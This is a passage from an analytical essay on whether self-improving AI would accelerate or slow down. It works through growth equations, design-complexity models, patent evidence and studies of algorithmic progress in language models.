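Naam's figures imply that every AI designs its successor from scratch. If it can start from its own design, it only has to do the additional work. The first AI's design represents 4 units of work and the AI does 8 more, so its successor reaches level √12, or 3.46. The next ones reach 5.09, 6.80 and 8.57. The gain per round approaches 2 levels, which is the linear growth that Benthall found when recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence. There is no ceiling, so the one in Naam's figures comes only from starting over each time. The percentage gains still shrink, from 73% to 47% to 34%, so a square law prevents acceleration whether or not each AI starts from scratch.

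How long a designer works also matters. A designer at level 4 can't build anything better in one round, but it could build a mind of level 8 from scratch if it worked for four rounds.

Gwern objects most strongly to the assumption that computing power is fixed. Naam himself had said that the chart leaves out the benefit of new hardware. With ten times the hardware, and research that speeds up in proportion, the ceiling under the square law would be 40 instead of 4. If the AI's hardware grew in step with its ability, perhaps because it earned the money to buy more chips, every generation would be twice as able as the last. Gwern points out that a curve of shrinking gains per unit of computing power can also be read as a curve of the rising computing power needed for each doubling of ability, and that an AI can keep doubling its ability as long as it can get more computing power.

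This is a strong answer to the claim that the process has to fade out. It's less useful to someone who expects a software intelligence explosion, in which the stock of chips is fixed by definition. In that case, Gwern has to rely on his other arguments.

One of them is that complexity theory, the mathematics of how computing needs grow with the size of a problem, is less relevant to real tasks than Naam suggests. Its most discouraging results are about exact answers in the worst case. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest route through a set of cities. No known method solves it exactly without an explosive increase in computing as cities are added, but by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is at most 0.0474% longer than the best one. Naam also mentioned protein folding as a problem that stays hard despite vastly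 cheaper computing. Gwern cites AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of many proteins accurately without solving the physics exactly.

These examples undermine the analogy with chemistry but don't show that designing minds is easy. Nobody has derived either the square law or a linear law from anything about minds. In Naam's formula, changing the exponent from 2 to 1.1 changes the ceiling by a factor of about 500, so his conclusion depends almost entirely on an exponent he chose by analogy.

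Naam also gives a real example of a feedback loop. The chip maker Intel uses tens of thousands of people, and probably millions of processor cores, to design better processors, which then help to design the next generation. The time per doubling has stayed roughly constant, which is impressive but not explosive. If anything, the example supports Naam more than he claims, since progress would presumably have slowed without the growth in research effort that Thorstad described. But people did most of the thinking at Intel, and faster processors helped with only part of the job, so we can't infer much from it about a loop in which the product does all the research. Naam returned to the question in 2026 with data from AI laboratories.

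Another science fiction writer, William Hertling (2014), agrees with Naam in *the singularity is still closer than it appears* that AI won't leap far beyond people in days or weeks. He adds that the square law leaves out the time an AI needs to test its ideas. Suppose it has 1,000 ideas, and each takes 10 hours of training, an hour of assessment and another hour to check that nothing else has got worse. A single round of improvements would then take 12,000 hours, or about 1.4 years. The AI could test several ideas at once, but not many, because Hertling imagines that it needs 10,000 computers just to run.

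Hertling still expects a great change, because software can be copied. If computing power doubles every 18 months, an AI that first needed 10,000 computers will need about 100 after ten years and one after twenty. By then there could be a civilisation of such systems, even if none of them is a better designer than the first. His disagreement with Naam is mostly about how much copying and speed can achieve without an intelligence explosion.

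### What evolution shows about difficulty

In a comment published with Plebe and Perconti's chapter, Yudkowsky's main objection to the slowdown hypothesis is that it doesn't fit the past. Natural selection took roughly half a billion years to get from the first brains to *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans. Getting from there to modern people took only a few million years, not a hundred times as long as the earlier stretch, and brains grew about fourfold in that time.

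He infers that improvements to minds were not getting harder to find, because natural selection applied roughly constant pressure and got results at a rising pace. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance was constant or falling. Unlike natural selection, an AI that designs AI would become a better designer as it produced better minds. Its effort would increase with its intelligence, and if recalcitrance didn't rise, growth would be exponential or faster. Yudkowsky argues that this would happen unless returns dropped sharply just above the human level. He says nobody has made a realistic model that fits both human evolution and the history of technology but shows no explosion once AI designs AI.

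In *New report*, Yudkowsky announced *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which develops the argument at greater length. In the announcement, he agreed with Anders Sandberg's earlier observation that several people had written formulas for sharp speed-ups in economic growth, but hardly anyone had tried to model Good's thesis itself. The longer work treats it as an open problem whether a mind can keep getting good returns by reinvesting its improvements in further improvements.

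If effort really was constant and results really did speed up, Yudkowsky's conclusion about feedback follows. Both conditions are hard to check.

Selection for intelligence was probably not constant. A large brain uses a lot of food, and for most animals at most times a bigger one may not have been worth it. If tools, language or life in larger groups made intelligence more useful to our ancestors, brains may have improved faster because selection became stronger, not because improving them became easier. But early humans lived in small populations and reproduced slowly, so natural selection acted on fewer individuals than it does in insects or fish. That would make the rapid change more impressive. Nobody knows how these effects balance.

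People also look back only along the lineage that led to them. Many other lineages had just as much time and never developed anything like human intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom's warning about luck applies here too, because only a species that got through all the difficult steps can look back and see that they went quickly.

Whether returns diminished during evolution depends on what is counted as a result. According to Gwern, animals with more neurons don't seem proportionately more intelligent. He gives the example of a cat, which has about eleven times as many neurons as a mouse but doesn't seem that much better at catching mice. He thinks each added neuron brought less than the one before, and yet people, with 86 billion, have remade the planet. Yudkowsky also rejects the slowdown argument, but he and Gwern disagree about whether returns were diminishing because Gwern measures what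 a neuron adds to behaviour, while Yudkowsky measures what a period of selection adds to intelligence.

Much of the human advantage over other apes also appeared in the last ten thousand years, when brains hardly changed. People could store what they learned and pass it on, so not all of this advantage should count as a return on better brains. An AI trained on human writing starts with most of this knowledge, so it can't gain the same advantage again, although AI systems might share new discoveries much faster than people do.

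The most important difference for the slowdown argument is that evolution can improve a brain without understanding it. It varies designs at random and keeps what works, so it avoids the difficulty that Allen and Greaves had in mind. Complexity still hinders evolution, because a mutation that improves one function and damages another usually dies out. Evolution is therefore poor evidence about scientists who must understand a mind before they can improve it. It is better evidence about engineers who train many versions of a network and keep the best, since they also rely on trial and error. Unlike evolution, though, engineers can choose what to try next.

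Yudkowsky's appeal to technology is weaker. He says that technology has historically produced increasing outputs from roughly constant inputs, but the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper notes that the inputs to computer hardware grew too. He also uses the comparison with a nuclear reactor. The forum post *Why AI may not foom* objects that thinking doesn't work like a chain reaction. A mind that has no immediate insight into a problem can usually fall back on a slower, more exhaustive search, so progress can continue without dying out or multiplying.

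Recalcitrance also need not start rising suddenly at the human level to prevent an explosion. Suppose it has always risen in proportion to I^0.1, where I is intelligence. Under constant selection, progress would slow by only about 37% while intelligence rose a hundredfold, a change that would be hard to detect in fossils. Once AI did the designing, intelligence would grow at a rate proportional to I^0.9, so its percentage growth rate would fall from the start. Critics would count this as a slowdown, but the AI would still become a hundred times as intelligent in only 27% more time than exponential growth at the initial rate would take.

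## How interactions between parts slow the improvement of a design

The critics' second premise, that more complex minds cost more to understand and improve, has a simple piece of arithmetic behind it. A design with n parts has n(n−1)/2 pairs of parts. Ten parts make 45 pairs and 100 parts make 4,950, so ten times as many parts bring 110 times as many places where one part could interfere with another. If a designer had to check every pair after every change, the work would grow roughly with the square of the number of parts, much like the law that Naam borrowed from chemistry. (The same formula counts the possible conversations in a team of researchers, but that is a cost of organising people.)

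The number of pairs alone proves little, because most pairs of parts in a good design don't interact. A car's radio, for example, doesn't affect its brakes. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon observed in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that few systems have equally strong links between almost all their parts. Even in an economy, the price of a product depends mainly on the prices and quantities of a few other products and on some general averages. If each of 100 parts affects four others, at most 400 of the 4,950 pairs interact. A designer cares about how many other parts a change will disturb, and that number can stay the same as the design grows.

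### A model of trial and error

In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) worked out how fast a technology improves when its parts affect one another. They treated a technology as a set of parts or production steps, each with its own cost. One step might be moving a box across a room, which a factory does first with a forklift and later with a conveyor belt.

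A grid that engineers call a *design structure matrix* records the links. Each part has a row and a column, and a mark in row i and column j means that a change to part j affects part i. Engineers draw up such grids for real products, including a car brake system with 13 components. In the model, the technology improves by repeating four steps:

1. Pick a part at random.
2. Look up which other parts it affects.
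3. Draw a new cost at random for the chosen part and for every part it affects.
4. Keep the new costs if their sum is lower than the old sum. Otherwise keep the old ones.

Interactions slow improvement at the last step. Suppose that costs lie between 0 and 1, that every value is equally likely, and that each part's cost has already fallen to 0.1. If a part affects only itself, a new draw is lower than the old cost one time in ten. If it also affects two others, the three new costs must add up to less than 0.3, which happens about once in 220 attempts. If it affects four others, the five new costs must add up to less than 0.5, which happens about once in 3,800 attempts.

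The odds of success also fall faster for larger groups. When every cost has halved again, to 0.05, the single part needs twice as many attempts per success as before, the group of three eight times as many, and the group of five 32 times as many.

In general, if each part affects d parts including itself, the chance of success is proportional to c^(γd), where c is the current cost. The parameter γ measures how hard it is to improve a single part, and γ = 1 is the case in which all costs are equally likely. A success lowers the cost by an amount roughly proportional to c. Multiplying the chance by the size of the gain gives

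dc/dt ≈ −Kc^(γd+1)

where t counts attempts and K is a constant. After many attempts, cost therefore falls in proportion to t^(−1/(γd)). The group size d is the *design complexity*, d*, when it is the same for every part. With γ = 1, the formula gives:

| Design complexity d* | Fall in cost when attempts double | Increase in attempts needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times |
| 2 | 29% | 4 times |
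| 3 | 21% | 8 times |
| 5 | 13% | 32 times |
| 10 | 7% | 1,024 times |

At d* = 2, each halving takes four times as many attempts as the one before, the same ratio as in the version of the imaginary laboratory where progress slowed. But the table shows attempts, not years, and a self-improving AI might make its attempts faster and faster.

The number of parts, n, doesn't appear in the exponent. A design with more parts spends longer in an early phase of slow progress, because each part is worked on less often, but after that its cost falls along the same kind of curve as a small design's with the same d*. This weakens the critics' premise as they usually state it. A mind with a million parts needn't be harder to improve in the long run than one with a thousand, unless its parts are also more interdependent.

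### One badly placed part

Real parts differ in how many others they affect, and then the average doesn't settle the matter. Suppose that any change to an engine disturbs four other parts, so the group has five members. That looks bad for the engine. But if a change to the fuel pump disturbs only the pump and the engine, the engine can also improve whenever someone works on the pump, and a group of two succeeds far more often than a group of five. What limits a part in the long run is the smallest group that includes it. Design complexity is the largest of these limits, taken over all the parts:

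d* = the maximum over parts i of (the minimum group size among the parts whose changes affect i)

One part can therefore hold back the whole design. McNerney and colleagues simulated a design with seven parts in which the worst part had a limit of 4 and the next worst had a limit of 2. The worst part came to account for most of the total cost, and progress stopped for long stretches, then jumped on the rare occasions when an attempt to improve that part succeeded. In another design, four parts shared the same worst limit of 2, and the total cost fell fairly steadily because the jumps averaged out. A technology's progress can thus pause for a long time even if the structure of its design hasn't changed. This is another reason to be cautious about Plebe and Perconti's three disappointments.

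The model's curve has the right general shape. Engineers have often found that a product's cost falls by about 20% each time its cumulative production doubles, and γd* = 3 gives almost exactly that rate. But any rate of decline matches some value of γd*, so this match is weak evidence for the model. A proper test would require measuring d* separately, and its value depends on how finely one divides the product into parts. McNerney and colleagues also say that γ is hard to measure and that production is only a stand-in for the number of attempts.

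Two of the model's assumptions matter more for AI. The first is that the designer draws every new version blindly, learning nothing from earlier attempts, whereas a competent engineer should do better. The second is that the links between parts never change, although redesigning them is a common way to improve a technology. For difficulty to rise as the "complexity brake" requires, d* would probably have to increase as the technology advanced, which the model allows but gives no reason to expect.

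### A test on 27 technologies

In *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, Basnet and Magee (2017) tested whether technologies with more interactions between parts improve more slowly. They compared 27 technologies, including batteries, aircraft and medical scanners, whose performance had improved by between 3% and 65% a year.

Basnet and Magee (2016) provide the theory behind the test in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*. They assume that inventors in all fields draw on a common stock of ideas, which grows exponentially because new ideas come from combining old ones. Under this assumption, the power law of McNerney and colleagues implies steady yearly progress. If the number of attempts doubles every two years and γ = 1, the cost of a technology with d* = 1 halves every two years, while the cost of one with d* = 5 halves every ten years.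 The yearly rate of improvement should be proportional to 1/d. It also depends on how performance changes with size, since some machines, such as blast furnaces, cost much less per unit of capacity when built bigger.

Design structure matrices were available for hardly any of the 27 technologies, so Basnet and Magee looked for signs of interaction in patents. Two readers went through 60 patents from five fields and noted the words that inventors used when one part of a device caused trouble for another. They started with 30 words and kept the roots of six: *prevent*, *undesirable*, *requirement*, *failure*, *disadvantage* and *overcome*. They rejected "problem" because in over 40% of cases it meant something else, such as an opportunity for a better product. Then they counted how often the six words appeared per 100,000 words in the 100 most-cited patents of each field.

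Aircraft, power transmission and flywheels had the highest word counts, and CT scanners, superconductors and MRI had the lowest. The correlation between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the word count was +0.56, with a p-value of 0.002, so chance alone would rarely produce a correlation this strong. When Basnet and Magee repeated the calculation on 20 random selections of 14 fields, the correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.81.

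A correlation of 0.56 accounts for a little under a third of the variation, which isn't surprising because the theory includes a second cause that the test left out. The measure is the greater weakness. In the patents that the two readers checked, between 72% and 98% of the uses of each chosen word referred to interactions, but the words could be common in slow fields for other reasons. Aircraft inventors, for instance, may write about failure mainly because failures kill people. *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* reports that fast progress also correlates strongly with how often later patents cite a field's patents and with how recent the field's patents are, but warns against reading such features as causes.

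Even if the result holds, it compares different technologies and doesn't show that the parts of any one technology interact more as it improves. The critics' argument needs something like this to be true. All 27 technologies improved at roughly exponential rates from 1976 to 2013, the period the data cover. This doesn't refute the critics, because exponential progress may have needed exponentially growing effort, as it did for computer chips.

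### Designing so that parts interact less

Designers can choose how the parts of a design interact. The forum post *The greater a technology's complexity, the more slowly it improves?* applied the result of McNerney and colleagues to self-improving AI, and one reader asked how much modular design could reduce the slowing. A modular design has groups of parts with strong links inside each group and few between groups.

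Simon explained the advantage with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Both have to put down their work whenever a customer phones. When Tempus does this, his unfinished watch falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of those into a watch, so he loses only the unit he is working on. If the chance of a call while adding a part is one in a hundred, Tempus finishes only about 44 of every million watches he starts. Hora finishes nine out of ten of his units, although he has to make 111 of them for each watch.

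Simon concluded that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch. *Suggestions for classroom discussion* (Saltzer, 1996), a set of notes for a computer engineering course at MIT, points out that Simon mistakenly counted the work lost per interruption instead of the work lost per finished assembly. On the corrected calculation, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps and Hora 1,174, so Tempus still needs roughly 1,970 times as many.

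Simon's other example, about opening a safe, is closer to design because the thief has to search for the combination, whereas the watchmakers already know how to assemble their watches. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A thief who has to find the whole combination at once needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he can solve the dials separately in about 500 attempts.

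The same thing happens in the model of McNerney and colleagues. If a change to any of 100 parts disturbs all the others, d* = 100 and doubling the attempts lowers the cost by only 0.7%. Dividing the parts into ten independent groups of ten reduces the number of interacting pairs from 4,950 to 450 and d* to 10, so doubling the attempts lowers the cost by 7%. Groups of three or four would be better still. A self-improving AI would therefore have good reason to put some of its effort into making its own design more modular.

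How far modular design could go is less clear. Saltzer notes that Simon gives no arguments against building systems from modules, and supplies some. A modular design may need more parts, rule out a function that somebody wants, or be hard to adapt to new circumstances. The right division into modules may also be hard to find among thousands that look equally plausible. A division that suits the current design can block a later improvement that requires changes on both sides of a boundary. Integration also still takes some effort, because somebody has to test whether the modules work together.

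Physics also limits how far designers can separate the parts of a machine. Basnet and Magee report that the engineer Daniel Whitney compared computer chips with machines that carry a lot of power. Chips process information at very low power, so their designers can isolate each component electrically from its neighbours. In a power-carrying machine, connected components have to match each other electrically or the machine wastes energy, and side effects such as heat grow with the power. Designers also save weight by giving one component several jobs, which creates more links between components. Software is even freer of these constraints than chips are. If AI systems were ordinary programs, written module by module, the argument that modular design avoids the slowdown would be very strong.

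### Whether trained networks fit the model

Today's AI systems are mostly neural networks, which are trained rather than assembled part by part. A training program sets the parameters, and changing one in an early layer can affect almost everything after it. If we treated the parameters as the parts in the model, d* would be enormous and improvement would be practically impossible.

Training works anyway because it doesn't make random draws. At each step, the program calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each parameter would reduce the network's errors, then adjusts all the parameters together. Dense interactions don't prevent progress when the designer has this kind of information. The model therefore fails inside a network, as its inventors' remark about intelligent designers would suggest.

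It fits the *training recipe* better, which is the set of choices people make before training starts, such as the type of network, the method for adjusting parameters, and the division of computing power between a larger network and more data. Researchers propose a change to the recipe, test it, and keep it if it helps. An AI that improves its successor would probably work on the recipe too, so it matters how strongly the recipe's parts interact.

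Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured this for language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They used small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, and replaced one modern component at a time with an older alternative. After each replacement, they retuned the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment is, and recorded how much more computation the network needed to predict text equally well. Most components changed this amount by less than a factor of two. The best placement of the normalisation step, which keeps the signals inside the network within a stable range, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 1.87 compared with an older placement. A newer way of encoding word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44.

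Researchers had usually assumed that such gains multiply, so that a doubling and a tripling of efficiency make a sixfold gain. The experiments contradict this:

| Comparison | Gain predicted by multiplying | Gain measured |
|---|---|---|
| Early transformer to modern transformer | 3.55 times | 1.33 times |
| Older network type (LSTM) to modern transformer | 21.7 times | 7.9 times |

The size of the shortfall depends on the method. Using single training runs instead of fitted curves changes the measured gains to 2.7 and 5.9, which narrows the gap in the first row and widens it in the second. In both cases the combined gain is smaller than the product.

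Gundlach and colleagues suggest an explanation by analogy with the Model T, Ford's early mass-produced car. Its engine may run worse in a modern car than it did in the Model T, because the parts around it don't fit. Judging progress in engines by this experiment would overestimate it, and doing the same for every other part would count some of the progress several times. The components of an AI training recipe have adapted to each other in a similar way. For example, the optimiser Adam helps transformers, but most of the best LSTMs used other methods.

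So the parts of a recipe do interact, but differently from those in the model of McNerney and colleagues, where improvements are hard to find because several parts must change for the better together. Here, the researchers could swap one component and retune little else, which suggests that d* for these components is low. But the interactions make the combined gain smaller than the sum of the separate gains. A company that adds up the results of separate tests will therefore overestimate its progress, as would an AI that judged its own improvements this way.

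### Gains that depend on scale

The largest gain in these experiments came from replacing LSTMs with a different type of network, the transformer. LSTMs, which process text one word after another, were the usual choice for language before transformers arrived in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues trained both types at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing, from about eightfold at a modest level of accuracy to 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolating this trend to the computing budgets of 2017 gives a 77-fold advantage.

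By the same extrapolation, the move from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a factor of 352 at 2023 budgets. A better division of computing power between network size and data contributes a factor of 3.7, which also depends on scale. All the smaller changes whose benefits don't depend on scale together contribute a factor of only about 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors give about 3,360, compared with an earlier estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues of 22,000 for 2012 to 2023.

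These figures rest on a very long extrapolation. The largest transformer had about 29 million parameters, and the 2023 budgets are at least tens of thousands of times larger than those of the experiments. Making the difference in slope between the two curves 25% larger or smaller gives totals from 485 to 35,860. More careful tuning might also have helped the LSTMs. The study leaves out changes made after 2023 and methods that improve a model after its basic training, and it only roughly estimates the effect of better data. But the transformer's advantage grew with scale within the measured range, so that finding doesn't depend on the extrapolation.

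The transformer complicates the case for a slowdown. In the model, a design with entangled parts improves ever more slowly because its links are fixed. Researchers avoided this slowdown by switching to a different design, and that one change provided about 72% of the estimated progress, measured on a logarithmic scale. An AI doing the research might also switch designs. But a field that depends on such replacements can't count on them arriving regularly, and most of the changes in the study were small.

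The dependence on scale is a bigger problem for those who expect a software intelligence explosion. If a newer design's advantage over an older one grows with scale, its measured efficiency keeps rising as companies buy more chips, even if nobody has a new idea. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a more recent kind of transformer that uses only some of its parameters for each word. As computing budgets rise, its efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but it remains twice as efficient as ordinary transformers throughout. Part of the apparent progress in software therefore comes from growth in hardware, and would stop if the stock of chips stopped growing.

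A new design as good as the transformer would still bring a large gain on existing chips all at once, but someone would have to recognise it first. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such an improvement may look unimpressive in small tests, or even make a small network worse, and prove useful only in a large one. An AI with a fixed stock of chips could try thousands of small changes with little computing power, but it could run far fewer of the large tests that reveal this kind of improvement.

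## One growth equation for both arguments

The design model gives the number of attempts each improvement takes, but a self-improving AI would also make more attempts as it improved. To see which effect is larger, we need an equation that includes both the amount of research and its difficulty. Economists have had one for thirty years, and several recent models of an intelligence explosion start from it.

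### Jones's research equation

The economist Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, set out to correct a prediction of the growth theories of the time. According to those theories, a country with more researchers should grow faster, and go on growing faster. Jones argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicts this. In the notation that Ord uses, the central equation of his alternative is

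dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises.
- L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each of them is.
- λ is the *parallel-research parameter*. It is at most 1, because people who work at the same time get in each other's way. Two companies racing for the same patent, for example, do much of the same work twice. If λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 52% faster.
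- β is the *research difficulty*. Earlier discoveries give researchers better tools, but they also use up the easy ideas, and β captures the balance of the two effects.

The role of β is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = δL^λ / A^β

The numerator is research effort and the denominator is difficulty, much as in Bostrom's equation. If β = 0.5, each doubling of A makes the next 1% improvement about 41% more work. With a fixed number of researchers and any β above 0, the growth rate keeps falling.

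Growth can stay steady only if effort rises as fast as difficulty, which requires A to grow λ/β times as fast as the number of researchers. We call λ/β the *returns ratio*, r. If r = 0.8 and the number of researchers grows by 2% a year, technology improves by 1.6% a year in the long run. Jones concluded that long-run growth depends on things like population growth, which most economic models take as given.

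### Evidence that ideas get harder to find

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) provide the best-known evidence for a positive β in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They treated growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each, and measured both in a range of industries, products and firms. Research effort rose substantially while productivity fell sharply. Thorstad's figure for computer chips, an eighteenfold rise in the effort needed for a doubling, is one of their results.

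Critics of the singularity hypothesis often cite this work, which shows that β is above 0. That only partly supports their case, because whether AI could sustain an acceleration depends on how β compares with λ. The chip figures give a rough idea of the ratio. Research effort rose eighteenfold, which is a little over four doublings. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over the same period. Each doubling of research effort therefore went with about five doublings of transistor count, which puts r for chips at about 5.

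Chip research can thus get steadily harder and still have a returns ratio far above 1. That high ratio didn't produce an explosion because doubling the transistors on a chip doesn't double the number of chip researchers, so people had to supply the extra effort. For AI, the question is what happens when the technology supplies that effort.

### When AI is the researcher

Suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. Let C be the amount of computing power that the AI has for research, and let A now be the efficiency of its software, meaning how much research labour each unit of computing power supplies. The total labour is then

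L = CA

Ord notes that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff made essentially this step in 1985, in a model where AI labour speeds up the improvement of chips. Putting CA in place of L in Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, this is the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p, and the growth exponent is

p = 1 + λ − β

Growth accelerates when p is above 1, which happens exactly when λ is larger than β (equivalently, when r = λ/β is above 1). Each time A doubles, the AI does research 2^λ times as fast, and the next doubling takes 2^β times as much work. The critics' third premise, that the work needed for each improvement rises faster than the designer's ability, means that β is larger than λ.

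Ord's r is the exponent p, not the ratio λ/β. The two are easy to confuse because both have their threshold at 1, but their values differ elsewhere. For example, if λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then λ/β is 1.2 and r is 1.1.

Comparing two values of λ, with β fixed at 0.5, shows how much a small difference matters. In both cases, each doubling of A makes the next one 41% more work.

- If λ = 0.6, then r = 1.2. The AI does research 52% faster after each doubling, so the next doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. After ten doublings, the next one takes half as long as the first did.
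- If λ = 0.4, then r = 0.8. The AI does research only 32% faster, so the next doubling takes about 7% more time. After ten doublings, the next one takes twice as long as the first did.

If the first doubling takes a year, the totals are:

| Increase in A | Years if r = 1.2 | Years if r = 1 | Years if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | 7.5 | 10 | 13.9 |
| 1 million-fold (20 doublings) | 11.2 | 20 | 41.8 |
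| 1 billion-fold (30 doublings) | 13.1 | 30 | 97.5 |
| Infinite | 14.9 | never | never |

The first three doublings take 2.8 years in the left column and 3.2 years in the right one, a gap that would be easy to miss in real data. A slowdown may also do little to reassure anyone who worries about powerful AI. In the right column, progress slows from the first year, but software still becomes a thousand times as efficient within fourteen years.

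### What the substitution assumes

Setting L = CA assumes that a 1% gain in software efficiency supplies exactly 1% more research labour. Cunningham and colleagues leave this figure open. They split the feedback into two loops and add their strengths. The first is the direct effect of present technology on further discoveries, which is 1 − β in Jones's equation. The second, which they call the core feedback loop, runs from better algorithms to more capable AI and from there to more research, and its strength is the product of the strengths of these two steps.

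If the first step is weak, the threshold rises. Suppose that 1% better algorithms increase the AI's research ability by only 0.5%. The core loop then has a strength of 0.5λ instead of λ, and r has to be above 2 for progress to accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues also measure efficiency by how little computation it takes to train a model to a given level, but reducing that computation doesn't necessarily make the model better at research or let it do research with less computation. If there were a hard ceiling on what models can do, progress in algorithms might even accelerate while progress in capability didn't.

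The first step could also be stronger than the model assumes. Ord points out that AI could use its research to become more intelligent as well as more plentiful, so he regards the model as something of a lower bound.

The parameter λ is less certain still. Economists estimate it from periods in which the number of researchers grew fairly slowly, while AI could multiply the research workforce by a thousand or a million. The research organisation Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* notes that the standard models assume every doubling of researchers brings the same proportional benefit, however many there already are. It argues that this is implausible because a project can absorb only as many researchers as there are separate useful tasks. In the example with r = 1.2, acceleration would end if λ fell from 0.6 to below 0.5. According to the paper,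 automating research would still probably produce a technological explosion, though perhaps a later one.

### The earlier arguments on one scale

Most of the arguments about self-improvement fit the same equation, although none of their originators used it. Most of the originators also ignored the efficiency lost by working in parallel, so the comparison below sets λ to 1, which makes the threshold β = 1.

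| Argument | β | p | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's most explosive case, where recalcitrance falls as 1/I | 0 | 2 | unlimited |
| The laboratory where each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last | 0.58 | 1.42 | 1.7 |
| Chalmers's equal percentage gains, if every generation takes equally long | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Naam's square law, if each AI starts from its own design | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Plebe and Perconti's doubt about even linear growth | above 2 | below 0 | below 0.5 |

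For Moore's law, r = 5 and λ = 1 give a β of 0.2. Whenever β is between 0 and 1, each doubling takes more effort than the last, but each added unit takes less, which is why Bostrom and Thorstad could draw opposite conclusions from the same trend. With λ = 1, this is also the range in which growth accelerates, so evidence that ideas are getting harder to find doesn't by itself show that an AI doing its own research would slow down.

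### Design complexity as a source of difficulty

Jones's equation does not explain the size of β, which has to be estimated from data. The design model of McNerney and colleagues suggests one explanation, which is that improvement slows down because a change to one part disturbs others. The following calculation combines the equation with the model and comes from neither paper.

McNerney and colleagues found that cost c falls with the number of attempts, N, according to

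dc/dN ≈ −Kc^(γd*+1)

Here d* is the design complexity and γ is the difficulty of improving a single part. Let c be the cost of a fixed amount of AI research, and let A = 1/c, so that halving the cost doubles the research that the same chips can do. In terms of A, the equation becomes

dA/dN ≈ KA^(1−γd*)

This has the same form as the last factor in Jones's equation, with β = γd*. Now suppose that AI makes all the attempts and that the number of attempts per year is proportional to A. That corresponds to λ = 1, and the result is

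dA/dt ∝ A^(2−γd*)

Progress accelerates only if γd* is below 1.

| γd* | r | p | Time per doubling of A, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.71 times as long |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | equally long |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 times as long |
| 3 | 0.33 | −1 | 4 times as long |
| 5 | 0.2 | −3 | 16 times as long |

This condition is hard to meet because every part affects at least itself, so d* is never below 1. If all costs for a part are equally likely (γ = 1), a design with no interactions is exactly at the threshold, and interactions that raise d* to 2 put it well below. Acceleration requires a γ smaller than 1, meaning that good versions of a part are more common than bad ones. With γ = 0.25, for instance, progress accelerates if d* is below 4.

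Ordinary industrial products are a long way from that. Their typical fall in cost corresponds to γd* = 3. An AI with the same value would need four times as long for each doubling as for the one before, even if it did all the research itself. But this figure comes from industrial products and may not hold for software.

The calculation also gives the "complexity brake" a more exact meaning. Suppose γ is 0.25 and an AI system starts with d* = 2, so that β is 0.5 and progress accelerates. If d* rises as the system becomes more advanced, acceleration ends by the time d* passes 4, and probably somewhat earlier, because the rise itself makes successful changes rarer. A system could therefore accelerate at first, as Good argued, and then slow down, as the critics argue, without running into any physical limit.

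Designers can counter this by dividing a system into more separable parts, which lowers d*. In this example, lowering d* from 5 to 3 takes the system back across the threshold. Designers can also lower γ. McNerney and colleagues note that γ depends partly on how effective inventors are, so a more able AI might face a smaller γ than its predecessor.

### How much depends on blind attempts

The biggest weakness of this calculation is that it keeps the model's assumption that attempts are blind and random. McNerney and colleagues mention an alternative in which attempts start from the current design, and say this could change the model's predictions.

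Suppose each new cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and twice the present one. Half of all attempts then succeed, whether a change affects one part or five, and no matter how far costs have already fallen. Each success lowers the cost by about the same percentage as earlier ones, so β is 0 and p is 2. The links between parts still affect the size of a typical gain, but they no longer make progress slow down.

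That version is too optimistic, since it assumes that every part can keep getting cheaper by the same proportion forever. Real research presumably lies somewhere between the two. An intelligence explosion depends on how quickly the chance of a successful change falls as the design improves, which the number of links between parts only partly determines.

Two other assumptions limit how well the calculation applies to AI. The model keeps the design fixed, so it leaves out changes like the move from LSTMs to transformers. It also uses cost as a stand-in for capability. McNerney and colleagues say that other measures of performance would work equally well as long as the parts' contributions add up to the total. Costs add up this way, but it's hard to see how research ability could be a sum of contributions from separate parts of a mind.

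To test the idea, McNerney and colleagues propose taking a technology's design matrices from successive periods, calculating d* for each, and checking whether the technology improved more slowly when d* was higher. A similar study of AI training recipes could show whether d* is rising, as the complexity brake would require.

### When the stock of chips grows

The analysis so far has held the stock of chips fixed. But the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues.

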